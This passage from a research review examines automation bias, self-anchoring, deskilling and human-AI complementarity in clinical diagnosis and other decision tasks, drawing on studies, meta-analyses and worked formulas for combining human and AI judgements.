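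Campagner and colleagues measured automation bias among clinicians who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. They compared how often these clinicians switched to the wrong answer with how often they kept the right one. A value of 0.2 means roughly one switch for every five times a clinician kept the right answer. The researchers also measured what they call self-anchoring bias, by comparing how often clinicians with a wrong first answer rejected right advice with how often they accepted it. A value of 2 means about two rejections for each acceptance.

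| Task | Clinicians | Accuracy of the aid | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Diagnoses from ECGs | 21 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Bowel disease on video | 274 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| All four | | | 0.19 | 2.00 |

Clinicians who were right at first usually stayed right, but across the four studies, clinicians rejected good advice more often than they accepted it. Under-reliance was strongest in the MRI study, which fits the earlier finding that radiologists give an AI system's predictions too little weight. Radiologists in the MRI study were right 79% of the time without the aid, which was 80% accurate, so they had little general reason to defer to it. Even so, Campagner and colleagues estimate that the aids in the four studies prevented about one error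 for every 11 decisions.

The timing of the advice probably explains much of the contrast with the mammography experiment, where radiologists saw the suggestion from the start. People who have already written down an answer have looked at the evidence and may be reluctant to change their minds. The kind of question may matter too. A radiologist can easily be persuaded to move to the next BI-RADS category, but changing "fracture" to "no fracture" means reversing the diagnosis. No single figure describes how often professionals follow wrong advice, because the rate depends heavily on when they see it and what they have to decide.

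### Does experience protect?

Dratsch's results suggest that experience partly protects radiologists from following wrong advice. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating. They still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases.

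Other studies also suggest that less experienced staff are more likely to follow wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents at two levels of training judged written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among the more advanced residents as among the less advanced ones. With only 20 residents, the true difference could be much smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than their more qualified colleagues.

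These findings seem to conflict with the view of Janhonen and colleagues that experts are no better protected than amateurs. The disagreement may arise because people follow wrong advice for two different reasons. Some look at the evidence but can't interpret it, and experience helps with that. Others have stopped looking, as the attention account describes, so their skill at interpreting evidence doesn't help. Experiments like Dratsch's mostly test whether people can interpret the evidence, because participants have one mammogram in front of them and nothing else to do. They may therefore overestimate how well a senior radiologist would resist wrong advice at the end of a long shift.

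### Does training about AI protect?

In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not stop doctors from following wrong advice. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial couldn't test this because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course.

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group one of two kinds of task. Some worked without GPT-4, some with it, and some with both GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well. One task was a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would usually get it wrong, but a careful person could find the answer in the interview notes and spreadsheet supplied. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 solved it, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the introduction. Newer models might well solve this problem, but the experiment still shows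 that teaching people to use a system can make them rely on it more without helping them notice its mistakes.

A different kind of training has worked better. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which some participants learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system's output. They did better than the control group. People who learn to verify output look at other evidence, while those who learn to word questions well only get more out of the system. The Pakistani course covered both skills, so it is hard to say which part failed. The researchers have since turned to prompts at the moment of decision, in Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

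A person's general attitude to AI may matter more than a course. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of independent experts, cites an experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions for annotating data (adding labels or other information to it). Attitude to AI predicted their performance better than age or any other demographic factor. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions.

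Beck and colleagues also required some participants to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting one saved them work. The participants were not professionals judging cases in their own field, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a hospital. But doctors also have an incentive to save work, and a hospital makes over-reliance easier if it lets them accept a recommendation with one click but requires them to write a paragraph to reject it.

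### Do planted errors exaggerate the harm?

In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations given to the affected group contained errors. Aids in clinical use are usually wrong less often, so the experiments may exaggerate some kinds of harm but not others.

Let w be the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, and f the share of those in which its advice turns a right decision into a wrong one. Then

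wrong decisions caused per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × w × f

If an aid gives wrong advice in 50% of cases and 20% of those errors mislead people, it causes 100 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases. If its advice is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same rate of misleading people produces 4 wrong decisions. People may check less when errors are rare, but even if 60% of the errors misled them, the aid would cause only 12 wrong decisions, and if every error did, it would cause 20. Studies with many planted errors therefore greatly exaggerate the total harm a mostly accurate aid does.

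These experiments may nevertheless understate the danger of each single error, because someone who sees several absurd recommendations in an hour becomes more suspicious than someone who has seen none for a month. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An aid's errors may be similarly easy to miss when they are rare, though the experiment did not involve an aid. A direct test would vary the aid's error rate among professionals doing their normal work, but the medical experiments described here each used a single error rate.

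Planted errors can also be easier to recognise than real ones, because researchers can insert a mistake into an easy case, where an attentive doctor should notice it. Real aids probably err more often on cases that doctors also find hard, such as a faint tumour in dense tissue. The doctor is then less likely to catch the error, but would also have been more likely to make the same mistake alone. Outside an experiment, a doctor can often examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, so a wrong first decision may be corrected before it affects the patient.

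In a Swedish screening trial summarised by Sánchez, AI support did not appear to increase the total number of missed cancers. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two radiologists. AI-supported readings found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard readings. If readers had started to miss many cancers that the system did not mark, more cancers should have caused symptoms before the next screening. The rate of such cancers was slightly lower with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Readers may still have missed some cancers because of the aid, but not enough to outweigh its help.

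That result holds only while the aid's errors remain rare. Suppose users have grown used to an aid that is wrong in 2% of cases, so f is 60%, and a software update or a new group of patients then raises its error rate to 20%. Until the users notice, the aid causes 120 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases instead of 12. This is more than the 100 in the first example, where the aid was wrong much more often.

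### Do people lose skill when they use an aid?

Noticing an aid's mistakes takes skill, and people may lose that skill if they seldom work without the aid. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss in four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

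In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were taking part in a trial, so the system was on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

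The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation, a longer-term trend and changes in the mix of patients. The later patients were somewhat younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the adjustment should have removed most of that effect. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns that other factors could explain the result. Workload is a plausible one, since the study counted 795 examinations before the system arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without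 AI, not counting the first 100 at each clinic after it arrived. Doctors who were much busier may have looked less carefully even if they had lost no skill.

The fall may also matter less for patients than it appears. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, with 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a harmful change, but they suggest that the growths the doctors missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

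If the loss is real, trials of the aid could overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points compared with examinations without it. Suppose the unaided detection rate of doctors in such a trial had already fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. An 8.1-point gain with AI would bring it to 30.5%, only 2.1 points higher than before they had ever used AI.

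Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors used an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

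| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI system helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the system than before getting it. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, since the 95% interval for the change in odds runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The results for the inexperienced doctors are less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

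Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who expects a marker on the screen may move their eyes less, as an earlier eye-tracking study found, and go back to searching properly once the marker is permanently gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no benefit from the system, so they may never have come to depend on it. The two studies also measured different things, so a doctor who started to overlook adenomas smaller than 5 mm would score lower in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

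A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues is also evidence against a lasting loss of skill. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection rates in examinations without AI held steady after the system's introduction, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. However, doctors could have improved through practice over three years, which could hide some loss from using AI. The Polish result is a reason for clinics to keep measuring unaided performance, but there is no good evidence yet that AI permanently makes experienced doctors worse.

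In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. An aid may therefore weaken judgement more than manual skill, and people need judgement to recognise bad advice.

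People who are still learning may be at greater risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, 52 mostly junior software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one. The quiz came soon after the task, so it can't show whether more practice would have closed the gap.

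## When a person and an aid together beat both

A skilled person working with an aid that is more accurate than they are can still be more accurate than the aid alone, because the two do not always make the same mistakes. The person adds more when their errors differ more from the aid's, and when they are better at resolving disagreements with it.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose a computer program forecasts a company's sales with a typical error of 10 units, and a manager's forecasts have a typical error of 15. (The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.) Both are unbiased, so their errors average zero over many products. Their errors have a correlation of 0.3, so the two forecasts tend weakly to miss in the same direction.

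If the company gives the program's forecast a weight of w and the manager's a weight of 1 − w, the typical error of the combined forecast is

√(w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·b)

Here a is the program's typical error, b is the manager's, and r is the correlation between their errors. A plain average (w = 0.5) has an error of 10.2, so the company would do better to ignore the manager. But the best weight for the program is

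w = (b² − r·a·b) / (a² + b² − 2r·a·b) = (225 − 45) / (325 − 90) = 77%

With a weight of 77% for the program and 23% for the manager, the error falls to 9.3. The weights do not have to be exact, since any weight for the program between 53% and 100% beats the program alone. But people often give advice a weight of less than 53%. Participants in Logg's experiment moved 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice, and a manager who did the same here would have an error of 10.5.

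The manager's best weight is (a² − r·a·b) divided by the same denominator. This weight is positive only if r is less than a/b. The weaker judge should therefore get a positive weight only if the correlation between the errors is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which in this example is 10/15, or 0.67.

| Correlation between errors | Error of a plain average | Manager's best weight | Error with the best weights |
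|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 31% | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 10.2 | 23% | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 14% | 9.8 |
| 0.67 | 11.5 | 0% | 10.0 |

A manager whose errors differ from the program's can be more useful than a more accurate one who makes similar errors. If the company hired a better manager, with an error of 12, whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the program's, the best combination would still have an error of almost 10. Combining the program with the weaker manager, whose errors are unrelated to the program's, gives an error of 8.3. These figures assume that neither forecast is biased. If staff usually forecast too high, as they did in the companies that Fildes and colleagues studied, the company should subtract the usual excess before combining the forecasts.

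Answers to a yes-or-no question can't be averaged. If the aid's vote always counts for more than the person's, the aid's answer is used whenever they disagree, and the person adds nothing. To do better together than either would alone, the person has to use something about the case at hand to decide which answer to follow. As in the earlier example of 100 cases, both the person's overrides and their switches to the aid's answer must be right more often than wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that if the aid is more accurate overall than the person, meeting the condition on overrides is enough, because the switches will then also be right more often than wrong. They assume that the person never departs from an answer that both share.

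### What 106 experiments found

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for synergy in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored the person alone, the AI system alone, and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

On average, the experiments showed augmentation, with the combination beating the person alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the experiments showed no synergy on average, because the combination scored 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone.

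Synergy averaged +0.46 when the person was better alone and −0.54 when the AI system was. In the experiment with hotel reviews and birds, synergy likewise appeared only with the birds, which people classified better than the aid did.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the aid. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that people tend to stick to their own answers, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

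Suppose that in 100 cases an aid alone gets 80 right and a person alone gets 70, with only the aid right in 22 and only the person right in 12. If the person accepts the aid's answer in 35% of the 22 and 15% of the 12, they gain 7.7 right answers and lose 1.8. They end with 75.9, about four fewer than the aid alone. If the scores are reversed, so that the person alone gets 80 right, with only the person right in 22 and only the aid right in 12, the same acceptance rates add 4.2 and remove 3.3. The person then ends with 80.9, slightly more than either gets alone.

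People in the bird study evidently had some idea of when the aid was right, because sticking to their own answers cannot explain the whole result. If the errors of the people and the aid were unrelated, the aid was right and the person wrong in about 14 of every 100 pictures. To raise their accuracy from 81% to 90%, people must have accepted the aid's answer in at least 65% of those cases, and in more if they also accepted some bad advice.

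### The same split among clinicians

Campagner and colleagues found a similar division in seven clinical datasets, some of which also contributed to the earlier finding that clinicians often reject good advice. In all seven, clinicians answered before they saw the aid's advice. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often clinicians were right when the aid disagreed with them and they kept their own answer.

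| Task | Clinician alone | Aid alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Lesions of the large bowel on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Diagnoses from ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
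| Signs of possible bleeding in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |

Synergy appeared in the three tasks where the clinicians were more accurate than the aid, and in none of the four where the aid was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call the second outcome a dominance trap, and suggest that people rely so heavily on a much stronger aid that they stop correcting its mistakes.

Their own counts suggest a different cause: in the four tasks without synergy, clinicians fell short of the aid mainly because they rejected its good advice. When they were wrong at first and the aid was right, they accepted its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. When they were right at first and the aid was wrong, they kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, so they were still correcting it.

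The data have other limits. Only the X-ray study and the study of large-bowel lesions used a real AI system, and the rest used simulated advice. The X-ray study, which had the largest gain, involved seven orthopaedists. Part of its gain is hard to attribute to the aid's advice, because it came from cases in which the doctor's first answer and the advice were both wrong and the doctor then changed to the right answer.

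### Newer AI systems, same pattern

Most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis was not generative. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published results for generative AI from an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. They used the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone to compare the person and AI together with whichever of the two did better alone.

| | 2024 (95% interval) | 2026 (95% interval) |
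|---|---|---|
| Compared with the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals overlap, so these figures are not evidence that combinations have become worse, but they do show that switching to generative AI has not by itself produced synergy. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, a smaller loss of −0.20 remained. The gain over the person alone may be somewhat overestimated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

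In both meta-analyses, AI helped people more when it was better than they were. This is consistent with the finding on synergy, because a stronger aid can improve a person's judgement more but also raises the score that the two together have to beat.

The kind of task mattered too. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, synergy averaged −0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure came from only 34 comparisons and was not clearly above zero, but the difference between the two was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a text or image while AI fills in the routine parts. In most experiments on choices, the person and the AI system each did the whole task, and the person then chose between the two answers. Diagnoses and bail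 decisions are usually choices from fixed options, the less promising kind of task.

In the 2026 results, combinations did better relative to both the person alone and the better of the person and the AI system when the two handled different parts of a task. In 2024, only three of the 106 experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few for a clear result. Explanations made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with larger gains over the person alone in 2026. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

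These are only leads for further experiments. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in several ways. AI agents also did almost all of the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. A checking agent from another developer's model family agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions about which papers to include. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

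### Did the experiments give people a fair chance?

Most participants in these experiments never learned which of their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were given the correct answers as they went along in only 10. The typical study had one session with about 30 cases and no practice. These conditions give people little chance to learn how good the aid is or on which cases it tends to fail.

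Berger and colleagues compared synergy in studies with and without such feedback:

| | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The only estimate clearly different from zero is the loss in studies that gave explanations but no feedback. Among studies with explanations, synergy was about 0.60 higher in those that also gave feedback, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues think that people need feedback to learn when to believe an explanation. This is plausible, but all 24 comparisons with both explanations and feedback came from four studies. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback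 may have done better for another reason.

Berger and colleagues also point out that averages over a whole session can hide learning, because they include the early cases, when participants knew least. In the three studies for which they had case-by-case data, participants moved towards the better-performing AI system over time if they had useful information about it, but not otherwise.

Even if feedback works in experiments, many professionals, such as bail judges, often cannot get feedback on their decisions. All the experiments also took place in a laboratory or online, and participants had only one task. Complacency is more likely when people have other tasks, so the experiments may understate how much people over-rely on aids at work.

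Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. As Berger and colleagues summarise it, many experiments give participants too little information for even an ideally rational person to identify the best answer. Researchers then have no grounds for calling a participant's choice biased.

For example, suppose a participant is 70% sure that a hotel review is fake, and the aid calls it genuine. If the aid is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the participant's, the chance that the review is genuine is

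(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

so the participant should follow the aid. If the aid is right only 65% of the time, the chance is 44%, and the participant should not. A participant who does not know the aid's accuracy has no way to tell which situation they are in, and may sensibly do either.

This is a good reason to be careful about blaming human irrationality for the lack of synergy, but the combinations still scored worse than the better of the person and the aid alone. Doctors often face the same problem as the participants when they start using a new aid, because they don't know how accurate it is on local patients until someone measures it.

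### Pooling separate judgements

An organisation can collect a person's judgement and an aid's separately and combine them with a formula, instead of asking the person to weigh the aid's advice. Berger and colleagues describe synergy from this kind of pooling as well documented. Because the formula sets the weights, pooling avoids the problem of people clinging to their own answers.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested pooling diagnoses from doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors. They had 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors, more than half of whom were still in training. They asked each of five language models for its five most likely diagnoses in every case.

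Software first converted the answers to standard medical terms, so that different names for the same disease counted as one. Each diagnosis received points from every list it appeared on. First place gave it the full weight assigned to that list's source, second place half the weight, third place one-third, and so on. Each model had its own weight, and all the doctors shared one. The researchers set the weights according to each source's accuracy on one-fifth of the cases and tested the result on the rest.

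Suppose a doctor's list of diagnoses has a weight of 1 and a more accurate model's list has a weight of 1.2. The model ranks heart failure first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the doctor ranks the clot first and does not list heart failure. Heart failure gets 1.2 points and the clot gets 1 + 1.2/2 = 1.6, so the clot wins even though the more accurate model ranked it second.

The five models pooled together did better than 85% of the doctors. Adding a single doctor's list still improved every model and the pool of five, because doctors and models made different mistakes. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and the individual doctor had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Doctors missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

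The models agreed with one another more than with the doctors, especially when the models were wrong. A second model is therefore less useful than you would expect from its accuracy, because it tends to make the same errors as the first. The better manager, whose errors resembled the program's, was less useful for the same reason. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

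Pooling also works particularly well for open-ended diagnosis. There are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so two wrong diagnoses will usually differ, while two correct ones will match. Correct diagnoses therefore collect more points. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so a single doctor and a single aid can gain from pooling only if each answer comes with a confidence rating.

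Zöller and colleagues say that the gains they measured are probably the most that clinics could expect. Editors had chosen the cases partly for their teaching value, so simple, common illnesses were probably under-represented. Pooling also takes a doctor's time for every case, because the doctor must reach a diagnosis without seeing the model's. Zöller and colleagues suggest saving time by consulting a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure.

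The models date from 2023 and 2024, and adding a doctor helped the best of them least. The formula for combining two estimates predicts this. If the sales program's typical error fell from 10 to 5, while the manager's stayed at 15 and the correlation at 0.3, the best weight for the manager's estimate would fall from 23% to about 1%. Doctors may therefore have less to add to current models, unless they have information about the patient that the models lack.

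### Does a doctor's review make a stronger AI worse?

Language models help doctors, though the average gain is modest. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 doctors and found a gain of 0.20 in Hedges' g (95% interval 0.12 to 0.29). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten studies that met their criteria. Doctors with a model scored about five percentage points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and treatment, but that figure comes from only two studies. The data were too sparse to tell whether the model helped or harmed diagnostic accuracy alone.

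In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues. They predict that AI alone will soon do better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at tasks such as taking a history, diagnosing and choosing drugs. In a passage that Medical Economics quotes, they write that human correction of AI is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

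Their argument relies partly on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and partly on medical trials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

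Doctors using AI did better in later trials. In a trial on treatment decisions with 92 doctors and five cases, doctors who used a chatbot matched the chatbot alone, according to Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. *AI Consilium* (2026) adds that they took longer than doctors without it. It also describes a 2026 trial in which AI helped doctors whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Neither trial showed that a doctor with AI does better than AI alone.

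The clearest recent evidence that a person with an aid can do worse than the aid alone comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an AI system that cited medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the system alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of its answers.

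The same counts show that the doctors rejected the system's good advice about twice as often as they rightly resisted its bad advice. In 61 cases the system was right and a doctor who started with a wrong answer did not end with the right one. In 31 cases the doctor rightly kept an answer that the system had contradicted, so the doctors could recognise some of the system's errors. In another six cases, a doctor abandoned a right answer although the system agreed with it.

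A more accurate system would leave doctors fewer errors to catch. This one used Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards. In a separate test on 2,207 questions, the same system built on GPT-5 was right 93% of the time. If doctors kept rejecting right answers at the same rate, their review would probably lower accuracy more with GPT-5 than it did with Llama. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also suggests that doctors are slow to change their minds. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI system disagreed, they corrected it in only 35% to 47% of cases.

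For written test cases, these results support Emanuel and colleagues' claim, but such cases leave out much of what a doctor could contribute. The doctor and the model read the same text, which contains everything needed for the answer. A doctor at the bedside can notice that a patient is short of breath, doubt the patient's account of which pills they took, or order another test. Such observations are the broken-leg cues that give a person a reason to override an aid. AI alone also has a weakness that doesn't show up in test cases, since a real patient may describe symptoms badly or leave out something important.

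epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of the essay for clinicians, raises further doubts. Two of the four essayists have a financial interest in the conclusion: one runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. They also dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the trial with 50 doctors used GPT-4, which is also long out of date.

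The American Medical Association rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that doctors have to stay involved, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Patients' preferences are a reason to keep doctors involved, but not evidence that a doctor's review makes the diagnosis more accurate.

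Accuracy also doesn't fully measure the value of a review, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Settling the question would take a trial that randomly assigns real patients' cases to either AI alone or AI with a doctor's review, and records the patients' outcomes. Such a trial would be hard to run because, according to epocrates, the rules on payment, regulation and liability are still based on having a supervising clinician.

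## Ways of working that reduce over-reliance

A doctor who has to approve an AI system's diagnosis needs to catch its errors without rejecting its good advice. A hospital can change when the doctor sees the advice, what information comes with it, and which cases the doctor sees.

### Judging first, then seeing the advice

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt hasty judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such functions on 199 people recruited online who received AI advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The advice came from a simulated AI and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

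In the ordinary designs, the advice appeared immediately, with an explanation. In the three forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
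| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the advice was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs therefore seem to have led participants to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. When the AI system was wrong, participants using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no advice.

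The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such friction but users of consumer products to abandon it.

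Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI system was wrong, the share of fully correct answers, including the replacement, rose from 2% to 11% with forcing among participants who enjoy mental effort. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount when answers were scored only on the choice of ingredient. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

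Professionals who answer first also seem to follow less advice, including good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI system's answer were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of when doctors see AI advice, using a customised version of GPT-4. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases in an hour. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered with conventional resources, then gave the AI their answers and could revise them after reading its analysis.

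The AI alone averaged 87% for diagnostic reasoning, with a median of 90%. The doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before its advice and 82% after. The three-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

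These results do not show that seeing advice first is safer. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI scored higher than the unaided doctors, so any order that made doctors follow the AI more would tend to raise their scores. The 75% also comes from the same doctors' first answers, so part of their seven-point gain may come from taking a second look at the case.

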